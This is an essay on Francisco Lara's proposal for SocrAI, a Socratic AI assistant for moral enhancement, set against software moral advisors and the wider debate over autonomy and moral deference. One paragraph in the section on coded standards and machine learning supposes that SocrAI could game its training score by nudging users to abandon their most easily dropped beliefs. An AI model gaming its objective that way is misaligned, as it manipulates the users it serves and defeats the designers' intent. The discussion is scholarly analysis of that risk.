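# Francisco Lara's Socratic AI assistant for moral enhancement

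## What is an artificial moral advisor, and what is it for?

Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, proposes a conversational computer program called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (*Science and Engineering Ethics* 27, article 42, June 2021). SocrAI would help people become more moral by questioning their reasoning, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues, and then letting them decide. Lara wrote the paper partly to argue against an earlier idea, the artificial moral advisor, which is software that recommends what to do based on the user's own values. The philosopher Julian Savulescu co-wrote the two main proposals for such software, in 2015 and 2017.

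### From drugs to software

The advisor came out of a debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Religions and schools have always attempted this, as Douglas, Earp and Savulescu note in *Moral Neuroenhancement*. Moral bioenhancement, a newer and more disputed idea, would use drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) lists candidates including the hormone oxytocin, the stimulant modafinil and antidepressants that act on serotonin.

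Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson gave the best-known argument that such measures are urgent. Human moral psychology took shape in small groups with primitive tools. People care about those close to them and respond weakly to the suffering of large numbers of strangers. This did limited damage when people could affect only those nearby, but modern technology lets them harm strangers across the world and far into the future. Persson and Savulescu expect this mismatch to end in ecological disaster or catastrophic war unless people's moral capacities improve. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, interpret them as arguing that biological enhancement should be compulsory if the species is to survive.

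Lara and Deckers summarize critics' objections to biomedical moral enhancement. The treatments may damage health or threaten autonomy and personal identity, and extra empathy may extend only to members of one's own group. If the treatments are optional, people who refuse them can exploit people who take them. Lara and Deckers add that the approach oversimplifies morality. A drug that makes someone more trusting does no good when the other person is a swindler. Acting well also requires reading the situation, deliberating and having reasons. Because software doesn't alter people's biology, they expect it to be less risky and less controversial, and they call its use for moral enhancement "moral AIenhancement".

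Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, respond to the objection that moral enhancement must fail because people cannot agree on a single account of right action. They concede that this may be a problem for some biomedical interventions, but argue that a program can work from a different set of values for each user. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, add a tactical argument for software. Conservative critics of bioenhancement mostly object to the biomedical means, and few of them mind people becoming better through schooling or with the help of a computer. An external program that people can use or ignore therefore puts the burden of proof back on those critics. Giubilini and Savulescu do not claim that software is better than drugs, since that would depend on whether the conservative objections are sound, which they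 leave open.

### Scoring options by the user's values

Savulescu and Maslen's "moral AI" would monitor, prompt and advise. It would monitor the conditions under which people reason badly. Lara and Deckers take from the chapter a list that includes lack of sleep, the time since the last meal, exhaustion, hormone levels, psychoactive drugs, heat and noise. For example, the AI might warn a user who has hardly slept that sleep deprivation makes people more likely to reach utilitarian verdicts (to put the greatest total benefit above everything else), so their present judgement may not match their more lasting principles.

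The prompting deals first with bias. The software might remind a user who is about to make a decision about fairness to set the candidates' gender aside where possible. The chapter also describes a second kind of prompt, which Lara's short summary of the proposal omits. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) report in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* that a "moral reasoning prompter" would take the user through a decision by asking questions, such as whether the act would cross a line the user had promised never to cross, or whether the user expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. So the 2015 design already included questions as well as reminders. But both of these questions direct users to commitments and feelings they already have, and neither prompts them to consider whether those commitments are good.

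Klincewicz quotes the advising part at length, and it is the most exact piece of the design. The user first sees a list of values. The sample list has nine:

- respecting other people's autonomy
- helping others
- not harming others
- justice or fairness
- legality
- environmental protection
- family and other close relationships
- keeping duties and promises
- maximising net utility

The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. Someone who cares a great deal about not harming others, a little about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0. For each course of action the software then works out how far it upholds or compromises each value, from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and scales the result by the weight. Savulescu and Maslen do not spell out the last step in the passage that Klincewicz quotes, but the natural reading is a weighted sum:

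$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the user gave to value $i$, and $v_i(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves that value. The software recommends the action with the highest total.

A further component observes the user's behaviour and can adjust the weights they set, for example by giving legality more weight if they keep putting it ahead of fairness. This is in tension with the case for an advisor, which is that people fall short of their own values. A program that learns values from people's conduct will also learn some of their failings.

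### Firth's ideal observer as software

Giubilini and Savulescu start from the same shortfall and divide it into three kinds of failure. People process information badly because they lack the time or the facts. They judge badly, as when a committed egalitarian makes a decision influenced by racist intuitions. And they act badly even after judging well, through weakness of will or even low blood sugar. Giubilini and Savulescu's first example is a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up.

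Giubilini and Savulescu base their proposal on Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of what moral statements mean. Roughly, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer is "omniscient", which for Firth means that it knows all non-moral facts, and "omnipercipient", which means that it can picture and use all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. One standard objection was that no such person exists. Giubilini and Savulescu agree that none does, and propose software that would bring people closer to the ideal.

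Disinterest, dispassion and consistency carry over largely unchanged. The software gives no person or thing special priority unless the user tells it to. It has no emotions to distort its reasoning, although it may still recommend emotions such as compassion for a person in pain or anger at a serious injustice. It gives the same answer whenever the values, relevant facts and kind of request are the same.

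Unlike Firth's ideal observer, Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor is not omniscient. Firth needed an observer who knew everything, because limiting its knowledge to the *morally relevant* facts would presuppose an account of morality, which is what he wanted to define. A working program must have some way of deciding which facts to look up, and Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values decide. The program looks up farming methods for a user who cares about animals and wages for one who cares about workers. It can then handle far more of this material at once than a person could, which is the closest it comes to omnipercipience. The program is not a normal human being, as Firth's observer is, but Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the user and the program together come close enough.

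Firth's observer made "absolute" judgements, meaning that they contained no hidden reference to what a particular person likes or believes. The artificial moral advisor relies on the user's values, so its recommendations always take the form "*if* these are your principles, do this". Giubilini and Savulescu accept this condition because they want the advisor to respect users' autonomy as moral judges. However, a recommendation can follow correctly from a bad principle. They think that ethical relativism is indefensible, and they describe the relativistic advisor as a practical first step. Later versions might not simply accept users' values as given. They might suggest what admired moral figures chose in similar situations, and might even become a "persuader".

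Most people could not fill in the "if" unaided, since few think of themselves as Kantians or utilitarians. So the software may ask them what they consider appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out a set of rules that fits each person. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) criticises advisors of this type for ignoring that people's values keep changing and are often not explicit. That is only partly fair, because the interview is meant to draw out values that users have never put into words, and Savulescu and Maslen's adjustable weights are a crude attempt to follow change. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the questions will also help users grow morally and that surprising advice will prompt reflection, but Lara disputes this.

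### A diner who cares about animals

Giubilini and Savulescu's main example is choosing a restaurant. An ordinary phone app can already find one that is close, cheap and decent. It takes in information about the city, models it as a map, picks out the places that meet the criteria and displays them. They argue that adding a moral criterion changes only one of the inputs to this process.

For example, when a diner is choosing a restaurant, the advisor asks whether any ethical criteria should count and offers some, such as animal welfare or fair trade. If the diner picks animal welfare, the advisor collects facts about menus and suppliers, rules out restaurants that serve meat from intensive farms, and recommends one that is vegetarian or buys only from non-intensive farms. It may also list other restaurants, ranked by how well each meets the diner's standards. It saves the principle for next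 time. If the diner's partner is vegetarian, the advisor could take that into account too.

A diner choosing a restaurant would probably do worse without an artificial moral advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which irrelevant details, such as a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign, swayed people who believed they were choosing on health or ethical grounds. They also point to an existing American app from the Humane Eating Project that finds restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised dishes.

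Savulescu and Maslen's scheme would use numerical scores to assess the same dinner. Animal welfare is not among their nine sample values, but they say the list is not exhaustive, so this example assumes that a designer has added it. It also assumes that the diner has promised to meet a friend at seven and cares somewhat about keeping promises. The scores below are invented.

| Restaurant | Animal welfare | Keeping promises | Total with weights 1 and 0.5 | Total with weights 1 and 0.2 |
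|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse next door, factory-farmed meat | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Vegetarian restaurant across town (the diner arrives late) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Nearby restaurant, meat from non-intensive farms | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The software recommends the nearby restaurant with meat from better-treated animals when promises have a weight of 0.5, but switches to the vegetarian place if the diner lowers that weight to 0.2. The monitor might also point out that the diner has not eaten since breakfast, and the prompter might ask about remorse.

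The diner chose the weights, but someone else chose the 0.5 in the bottom row, which means that meat from a non-intensive farm goes halfway towards fully upholding animal welfare. A diner who thinks it wrong to kill animals for food at all would put −1 there, and the third restaurant's score would drop to −0.5 under the first set of weights. Giubilini and Savulescu's version has the same gap, though it is less visible, because someone must still decide whether "animal welfare" rules out all meat or only meat from some farms. In both designs, the label on a value leaves moral questions open, and the designer answers them if the software does not ask the user.

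### Experts, filters and bad values

Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine ready-made versions of the advisor, which users could choose if they would rather not specify criteria themselves. A Catholic moral expert could enter criteria for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know what Catholic doctrine requires in a given case, and a utilitarian philosopher could do the same for utilitarians.

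Because the advice depends on the user's own criteria, the software would serve a psychopath's aims as efficiently as a saint's. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose "moral filters" that limit which criteria the program accepts, so that it never advises anyone to kill or steal, for example. A pool of moral experts would help to set the filters, though they do not say how anyone would choose the experts. They defend the filters on practical grounds, arguing that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life without settling whether morality is objective. They grant that killing or stealing is occasionally right, for instance to save someone from starvation, but reply that such cases are rare and that users would know not to rely on the advisor in them.

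Filters of this kind stop crimes, but most bad values are not criminal. Klincewicz, writing about Savulescu and Maslen's version, imagines a man, John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John has given justice and benevolence the highest possible weight, so the software advises him to report the officer. He does nothing, because in his eyes Chinese people do not fully count. Every value John entered would pass a filter against killing and stealing. The problem is whom he applies those values to, which a list of weights does not capture. Savulescu and Maslen do say that common morality requires some objective standards, but Klincewicz doubts that an advisor tied to its user's values could achieve even modest moral enhancement, let alone enhancement on the scale that Persson and Savulescu's argument calls for.

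Klincewicz may expect too much of the advisor. It would be useful to people like the diner and the person with the empty cup, who have decent values but poor information. But the warnings about ecological collapse and war were about people who care too little for distant strangers, and an advisor that accepts its users' level of concern for strangers would do little to change that. Klincewicz's remedy is a program that argues with its users from moral theories such as Kant's or utilitarianism.

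## Why does Lara reject advisors that recommend what to do?

Lara thinks that using an artificial moral advisor won't make people better at moral thinking. They may choose better restaurants, but by relying on the software rather than their own thinking. His objection is about autonomy, and he also raises it against moral bioenhancement, machines that make moral decisions for people, and robots that nudge. His argument against the advisors is roughly as follows, though he doesn't number the steps and leaves the third unstated.

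1. Moral enhancement means making people more competent to reach their own moral decisions autonomously.
2. People decide autonomously when they act on values that they have examined and made their own, and have the resolve to follow them.
3. People become more competent at this only by practising it, which means examining their values and working out what those values imply in particular cases.
4. An advisor works out the implications for its users and does not require them to examine their values. They only have to enter the values and then accept or reject the advice.
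5. So using an advisor is unlikely to make people more competent to decide autonomously.
6. So an advisor is unlikely to enhance its users morally.

### Autonomy as self-determination

Step 2 replaces a more familiar idea of autonomy. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris objected to moral bioenhancement partly because he thinks autonomy requires the "freedom to fall", the possibility of doing wrong. Savulescu and Persson answered with a thought experiment about a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only those that would lead to atrocious acts. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu argue that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine, and that protecting victims justifies the limits. Harris replied in *Moral Blindness* (2016) by questioning whether anything can be a moral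 enhancement if it prevents people from autonomously choosing to try to be good.

Lara agrees with Savulescu and Persson that a person too committed to morality to consider doing wrong is no less free than a wrongdoer. But that person has ruled out wrongdoing for herself, whereas the God Machine overrules people from outside. Lara's idea of autonomy as self-determination captures this difference because it concerns who governs an action rather than how many options were open.

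For Lara, self-determination requires people to endorse the values behind their actions after giving them some rational thought, and to have enough confidence, resolve and self-control to live by them. He cites empirical studies suggesting that moral decisions always combine feeling, thinking and motivation, and he describes autonomy as a balance between these that people have to find for themselves. Finding that balance is hardest in dilemmas and unfamiliar situations.

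### Drugs, deciding machines and nudges

Forcing a moral treatment on someone would clearly violate self-determination, but Lara argues that treatment with consent also undermines it. A drug or brain implant changes people's attitudes without engaging their reasoning, so they are "passive recipients". In cognitive therapy or adult education, by contrast, people can think about the changes as they happen, refuse some of them or stop. A sudden change can also break the continuity of someone's life story. Lara cites studies of patients with deep brain stimulation (electrodes implanted in the brain) who struggled to adopt a new self-image. Some of them became depressed.

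Some treatments might increase autonomy even on Lara's account. Savulescu and Persson imagine a pill that helps a selfish person see other people more clearly but still leaves the selfish person to deliberate. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, argues that implanting a powerful desire to give to charity might restrict a person's true self, but that reducing emotional biases, or the temptation to act against sincere moral judgements, need not. Better self-control would even add to the resolve that self-determination requires. Lara responds that such finely tuned treatments are not close, and that crude ones could suppress the anger that a grave injustice deserves. His objection is therefore to the treatments likely to exist soon, and it might not apply to a precise enough drug.

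Lara's objection to machines that decide for people is simpler. Eric Dietrich has argued that humans should bring about their own extinction and leave the world to ethical robots. James Gips suggested, more modestly, that machines could correct or override human decisions, since they do not tire or play favourites. Lara objected in 2021 that even if such a machine were always right, people would merely be obeying it, and their reasons for behaving well would come from outside themselves. This objection does not depend on the five problems he and Deckers had raised earlier, which included disagreement about which moral theory to build in, programmers' mistakes, and an end to moral progress if nobody could challenge the machine's morality.

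A nudge makes one option more likely by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin give the example of companion robots that would encourage attitudes in line with the political philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. The owner could always resist, but Lara thinks this freedom is too small to matter much, because such nudges exploit mental shortcuts instead of offering arguments. A robot that learned from its owner's past behaviour could also keep adjusting its nudges, using methods too opaque for anyone to inspect.

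Lara does not object to nudges that make people more reflective, such as a suggestion to wait before deciding. He includes in this group a later proposal by Klincewicz for robots that encourage Stoic habits, like not worrying about things beyond one's control. This exemption is doubtful, because encouraging that habit means taking a position on moral questions, such as how much a distant famine should trouble someone who can do nothing about it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* criticizes both the Stoic robot and the Rawlsian one for being tied to a particular philosophy.

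### What the advisors leave undone

Lara grants that the two advisors respect autonomy more than deciding machines or nudging robots do, because users supply the values and can reject the advice. But he objects that users can follow the advice without understanding it. When the advisor recommends the nearby restaurant with meat from non-intensive farms, the diner does not need to know why it ranked above the vegetarian one, or that giving promises less weight would have changed the result. A diner who accepts the recommendation without asking why shows moral deference, which means adopting a moral verdict because a trusted source gives it, without grasping the reasons.

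Lara predicts that without the advisor, such a diner would go back to making the same decisions as before. Following the advice has given the diner no practice in connecting values to choices. Lara and Deckers predict the same result if the machine broke down, and they blame a design meant to produce right decisions rather than better decision-makers.

He also expects users to become more attached to the values they started with. They can change them at any time, but people are generally reluctant to revise their moral views. Lara thinks they will be even more reluctant if they believe a reliable computer system supports their decisions. He points out that Savulescu and Maslen acknowledge that their system could encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

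These predictions are plausible, but Lara gives no data for them, and they depend on details of the design. An advisor could show the diner its scores, and a diner who saw that free-range meat got half marks for animal welfare might well dispute that score. Both designs also include some questions for the user. Lara is right that neither advisor *requires* its users to follow the reasoning, but many may still do so.

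### Competence, conduct and outcomes

Lara begins with a condition, saying that the advisors are unsuitable "if we adopt the view" that moral enhancement consists of greater competence to choose for oneself. He values autonomy because he considers it crucial to well-being and to what a person is. Those are good reasons to value competence, but they do not rule out counting better conduct without it as an improvement. If moral enhancement includes any deliberate improvement in how people behave, an advisor that steers the diner away from factory-farmed meat has morally enhanced the diner.

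Defenders of the advisors also appeal to autonomy. Savulescu and Maslen say that their system would enhance it by helping users overcome their psychological limitations. According to Klincewicz, they reason that the system prompts users to reflect on and assent to values, then helps them follow those values more successfully. Giubilini and Savulescu make a similar claim for their advisor. One of their examples is a committed egalitarian whose judgements are sometimes racist. An advisor that corrected for this would bring her decisions closer to values she really endorses, and living by such values is part of what Lara means by self-determination.

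Lara disagrees with Savulescu and his co-authors partly about how to judge the software. They care how well people live by their values with its help, and he cares how well people could do so without it. Glasses don't improve the wearer's eyesight once they come off, but people don't consider them a failure for that, so Lara needs a reason to treat moral judgement differently from eyesight.

Lara's conclusion also goes further than his argument. He calls bioenhancement, deciding machines, nudging robots and advisors "unviable" because they bring "either a decrease or at least no increase in personal autonomy". For advisors, he has argued only that there is no increase. Software that improved people's conduct without changing their autonomy would still do some good. To show that advisors reduce autonomy, he would need evidence that people who rely on them become worse at judging for themselves.

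This gap matters because Lara expressly declines to assess a reply from some defenders of bioenhancement, who accept that it may reduce people's autonomy but argue that better outcomes could make up for the loss. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. It also quotes Savulescu and Persson's claim that having no victims of serious crime would outweigh any freedom lost to the God Machine. Lara instead asks whether AI could bring the same benefits without any loss of autonomy.

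That is a reasonable way to proceed if a Socratic assistant would improve people's conduct as much as an advisor would. If it would improve conduct less, choosing it means giving up benefits, many of which would have gone to farm animals and underpaid workers. The reply that appeals to better outcomes is also stronger for advisors than for drugs. If an advisor merely fails to increase autonomy, its benefits don't have to outweigh a loss of autonomy.

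### Advice that surprises the user

Lara's 2021 summary of Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal omits their answer to the charge that advisors discourage reflection. They expect the software to give some advice that users find counterintuitive, which they think will push users towards reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The equilibrium is "narrow" if the person stays within one moral outlook and "wide" if the person also weighs rival outlooks.

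One example is a user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, impartially and with the greatest possible effect. The advisor would often tell this user to give most of their income to charity, which seems to go beyond what duty requires. The user might come to believe that giving away a substantial part of one's income is a duty. They might follow a milder version of the advice, giving, say, a third of their income instead of half. Or they might decide that utilitarianism demands too much, and move to a different theory or to an "easy rescue" version, which requires people to do the most good only when the sacrifice is not too great. In that last case, the user has started to compare moral theories, as wide reflective equilibrium requires.

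This is a good reply to Lara's claim that the user is left only to accept or reject the advice, because the utilitarian has instead rethought a principle. In their earlier paper, Lara and Deckers give reflective equilibrium only a sentence of criticism, saying that it is hard to see how the advisors would foster wide reflective equilibrium or bring about agreement between people who use different versions.

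But the effect is probably limited. Most advice about where to eat or which bin to use will not surprise anyone. A surprised user may also respond badly, as Klincewicz's John does when he explains away the software's advice to report the police officer. A user who settles on a third of their income could have thought carefully or just haggled. Surprises should also become rarer, because Giubilini and Savulescu want the advisor to store the user's revised criteria so that later advice better fits the user's considered judgements. A program that routinely questioned its users would not need to surprise them first.

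### Is it wrong to defer to a moral expert?

Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, argue that moral deference can be both autonomous and wise. They describe a man who often reacts impulsively in ways he considers wrong once he has cooled down. His friend reacts immediately in the way the man himself would after a couple of days. The man has good reason to trust his friend's judgement over his own, and the decision to do so is his. In an emergency, there may be no time to consider reasons at all. They add that moral understanding is not the only thing that matters, and that a person who cares about nothing else in morality is, they think, as much at fault as one who does not care about it at all. They also reject the worry that taking advice turns people into "moral cripples", because it is an empirical claim and nobody has produced data for it.

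Even so, they agree with Lara that the two advisors make users too passive, and they prefer SocrAI. (Their paper came out of research projects on the Socratic assistant.) They call SocrAI a moral expert because it can help people see what they have good reason to do, but note that it gives no verdict to defer to. These views do not fit together well. If trusting an expert's verdict can be wise and autonomous, making users passive is not enough reason to reject an advisor. And a program that only asks questions would be least useful in an emergency, one of the situations where they think deference makes most sense.

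In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) are more hostile to deference, which they contrast with what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but when she looks, her knowledge does not depend on his reliability.

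Taking someone else's word hardly matters for facts about the weather, but Landes and colleagues draw on other philosophers for three reasons why it matters in morality. Alison Hills argues that people who know only *that* something is wrong, and not why, cannot judge new cases well. Someone who has only been told not to steal from a friend may not know how to judge a different kind of theft. Iskra Fileva argues that everyone owes it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who leave it to authorities free-ride on everyone else. Robert Howell argues that people can behave well on someone else's word without developing the virtue that should lie behind the behaviour, as when a person becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend said it was right.

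These reasons help Lara with the comparison to glasses. Landes and colleagues also argue that moral skill, unlike the skill of reading a map, has value in itself, so no gain in other abilities could make up for losing it. They warn that advisors could cause this loss. As evidence of lost skills, they cite the harm that regular use of satellite navigation does to people's spatial memory, but moral judgement may not work the same way.

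They then rank the existing models, placing machines that take over moral decisions last as "the purest form of authority machines". The advisors of Savulescu and Maslen and of Giubilini and Savulescu rank higher because users supply the values, but these advisors still encourage deference and complacency. The Socratic assistant ranks highest, together with a newer proposal called iSAGE, which Voinea helped to write.

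This ranking is less secure because Landes and colleagues also say that the user's attitude to the software matters as much as the form of its output. A question such as "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, and a flat assertion can make people think if they treat it as something to argue with. By that standard, an advisor could inspire users who challenged its recommendations, and a Socratic assistant could become an authority for users who kept trying to guess the expected answer.

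Landes and colleagues also define moral enhancement differently from Lara. They think it must improve motivation, so that people become more willing to do what is right for its own sake, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. They expect Socratic questioning to achieve this indirectly, by making people more critical of their own positions and more alert to what matters morally. But someone could become much better at examining arguments without becoming more willing to give money away.

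### A model of the user's own values

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues propose iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics). It would be a large language model further trained on material about one person, such as their reflections on ethics, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and perhaps records of their behaviour. iSAGE would infer users' values, so they would not have to list them. When asked for advice, it might reply that someone who has made the user's past choices ranks certain values above others and would therefore probably choose a particular option. It would also give the factors behind this answer, their weights and its confidence in the answer.

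For example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE could detect from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often. It could suggest video calls before her next trips, and point out that over the past year career and success have become more important to her relative to family and loyalty. Alex could then consider whether she wants this change.

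iSAGE answers part of Lara's objection. Alex would see reasons along with the advice, and evidence of a gap between her conduct and her stated values gives her more cause to reconsider them than a weighted list would. It might even do better here than questioning, since a Socratic assistant would rely largely on what Alex says, and she may sincerely say that family comes first. If iSAGE stopped working, she would still know that she had been drifting away from them.

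But Alex could also accept the advice without reading the reasons, just as the diner could. Those reasons, such as her having often put work first, help predict what she will do next but don't show that she should do it. Her records don't show whether she has changed her values or is failing to live up to them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* describes iSAGE as hypothetical and untested, and concedes that it could cause a kind of moral deskilling by making users doubt their picture of themselves. An environmentalist who learned how far she had fallen short might give up on the cause.

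Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, identifies a related risk, "narrative deference", in people who use language models to work out the story of their own lives. Lara's view of autonomy requires people to decide for themselves which values are theirs, so this would be a serious problem for iSAGE. If Alex simply accepts the software's description of her as someone who now puts her career first, she has let it decide which values are hers.

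## How would the Socratic assistant work, and is it neutral?

Lara and Deckers worked out the basic procedure in their earlier paper, and Lara expanded it in 2021. The user, who always has "the first and the final word", begins by giving a tentative answer to a moral question. The assistant questions the answer and points out possible flaws, and the user then defends or revises it.

Lara notes that the people Socrates questions in Plato's early dialogues often become tense or hostile, and that Euthyphro ends his conversation by saying he is in a hurry. Lara prefers the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps other people give birth to wisdom he doesn't have. Lara hopes that users will resent the questions less if the program has no doctrine to lead them to.

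Lara and Deckers could also draw on simpler teaching programs. One was about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and at intervals had to say whether his request should be granted. After each answer, the program presented material that might change their minds.

### An illustration: Flora's lunch

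The following conversation is invented. Its main character, Flora, comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who imagine her choosing between roast beef, chicken, salmon and quinoa after her friends have argued about meat. The questions are modelled on a list in Lara and Deckers's paper.

Flora says she will have the chicken, because she thinks eating meat is fine if the animal had a good life. The assistant asks what she means by a good life, and she says going outdoors and not being in pain. The assistant tells her this chicken probably came from a factory farm. Flora switches to the beef, which is from a local farm.

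The assistant asks Flora whether suffering is her only reason for caring how animals are treated, and she says it is. It reminds her that she said last week that killing a healthy dog is wrong, even if it is painless, and asks how she can hold both views. Flora answers that dogs are companions. The assistant asks whether it would be all right to kill a stray that nobody is attached to. She says no, and admits that she can't explain the difference between the stray and the cow.

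The assistant outlines what a utilitarian and a defender of animal rights would say about painless killing, and mentions that most people see nothing wrong with eating beef. It adds that Flora has slept badly and might want to settle the question another day. She orders the quinoa for now. If she had kept the beef, the assistant would have accepted that too.

### The six original functions

The conversation uses five of the six functions that Lara and Deckers describe. The remark about the factory farm provides empirical support. Facts cannot prove a moral judgement, but they can undermine one that depends on a false belief. Asking about "a good life" improves conceptual clarity. For this, the software would draw on dictionaries and records of how people use words. It would also draw on experts in ethics, because words such as "person", "guilt" and "death" carry moral assumptions.

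The assistant asks about the dog to test Flora's logic. It could also set out her argument formally or name a fallacy in it. It then tests the ethical plausibility of her view by comparing it with moral theories and common opinion. Lara and Deckers don't want the assistant to favour common opinion, but they include it because they think logic alone can lead to foolish conclusions. The comment about sleep is a warning about her condition, based on the kind of monitoring Savulescu and Maslen proposed.

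The assistant's remaining function is to advise on carrying out a decision. Lara and Deckers compare this to software that helps doctors match symptoms with a diagnosis and treatment. If Flora decided to avoid factory-farmed meat, the assistant would find out which dishes met that standard. This is close to what Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor does for its diner. Flora would at least have examined her principle first, but she still wouldn't need to understand how the software got from the principle to the dish. Lara's complaint about advisors therefore applies to this part of his design.

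Lara finds support for the approach in *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016), which proposes improving how people reason without telling them what to conclude. It lists six features of a good moral reasoner: logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy and avoidance of bias. Schaefer and Savulescu adapted the list from a 1951 paper in which John Rawls described competent moral judges without referring to their moral opinions. However, they want people to reach correct moral judgements more often, whereas Lara wants people to reach their own conclusions.

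### Empathy through virtual reality

In 2021 Lara added a seventh function, helping users understand how other people think and feel. He calls this cognitive empathy and distinguishes it from compassionate empathy, which includes wanting the other person not to suffer. Schaefer and Savulescu make a similar distinction, because a program that promoted sympathy would presuppose that people ought to relieve suffering.

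The assistant would use virtual reality, which Lara expects to spare users most of the effort of imagining another person's situation. Rueda and Lara (2020) explain in *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* that a headset can make users feel present in a simulated place, and that a digital body that moves in time with the user's own can come to feel like theirs.

That effort may be necessary, though. In *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021) reached that conclusion by pooling the results of earlier studies. They suggest that evocative scenes arouse emotional empathy automatically, while cognitive empathy may require people to use their own imagination. If so, virtual reality would strengthen the emotional empathy Lara wants to avoid and do little for the cognitive empathy he wants. Later reviews reached different conclusions,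 and one that covered 111 papers found that gains in emotional empathy faded while gains in cognitive empathy lasted.

Ramirez and colleagues object that using virtual reality to promote empathy deceives people into thinking they can become someone else. Lara and Rueda (2021), in *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone"*, reply that users should imagine how they themselves would think and feel in the other person's circumstances. This avoids the deception but falls short of cognitive empathy as Lara himself defines it. Schaefer and Savulescu point out that people differ in how they experience pain or respond to a slur, so one person's reaction is a poor guide to another's. Rueda and Lara also describe evidence that people behave in line with the stereotypes attached to their virtual bodies. A user who spent ten minutes as a slaughterhouse worker might therefore experience mostly their own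 ideas about such workers.

### Coded standards and machine learning

Lara proposes a "hybrid" design for SocrAI. Programmers would code the standards of good reasoning, and the software would learn from experience how to apply them and how to talk to people. Designers who code moral principles into machines have trouble when the principles conflict. Lara expects standards of reasoning to conflict less often, because a demand for clear concepts will seldom clash with a demand for evidence.

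He also sees little danger in letting SocrAI learn, because it would learn only how to get better arguments out of people, whereas a machine that learns how to act might learn to do something wrong. SocrAI might learn, for example, that users become more precise if it lets them follow a vague idea to the end before challenging it. But a learning system can find undesirable ways to score well. If SocrAI's score depended on how many contradictions users resolved, it could learn to push them towards giving up whichever belief was easiest to drop, which for Flora might be her concern for animals.

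Lara's technical models for SocrAI were Project Debater, an IBM system that debated with people, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Project Debater searched large collections of documents for well-structured arguments and pulled out evidence for and against a claim. Lara says both would need considerable adaptation, since they were built to argue convincingly, whereas SocrAI is meant to improve the user's arguments.

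He also says that GPT-3, unlike other models, did not require pre-training on a large body of text or fine-tuning for particular tasks. He is wrong about pre-training. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, and the P in its name stands for "pre-trained". GPT-3 could often do without fine-tuning, because a few examples in the user's request were enough. The error matters for Lara's argument because a model trained on that much human writing picks up moral opinions from it, whatever standards of reasoning programmers add later.

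### What changed between the two papers

Lara and Deckers deny that computers can be moral agents. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some unknown animals on a beach that look just like mussels. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop. They argue that moral judgement needs this kind of emotional sensitivity, and they know of no computer that has any.

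In 2021 Lara nevertheless classed SocrAI as an artificial moral agent, because it would judge users' answers and respond to new situations without human help. The change is mostly in terminology. He places SocrAI one level below full moral agents, which would have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The earlier paper had already allowed that such a program could apply a standard of consistency without understanding why consistency is good.

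Lara and Deckers originally expected people to trust software with a personality like their own, and welcomed assistants that matched the user's emotional state. But in 2021 Lara rejected this kind of imitation because it could make users dependent on the assistant or help a malicious designer manipulate them. He also dropped the idea of winning trust by publishing the assistant's success rate. Instead, users would be able to pause the conversation and ask where its information came from. This suits the design better because success is hard to define for a program that leaves the final judgment to the user.

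### Would it train sophists?

Lara considers the objection that a neutral assistant has no way to tell whether its users have improved. It might only make them better at defending whatever they already wanted to believe, which is what Plato accused the sophists of teaching. Lara replies that many widely held moral positions would fail if people had to be consistent, use clear concepts and get their facts right.

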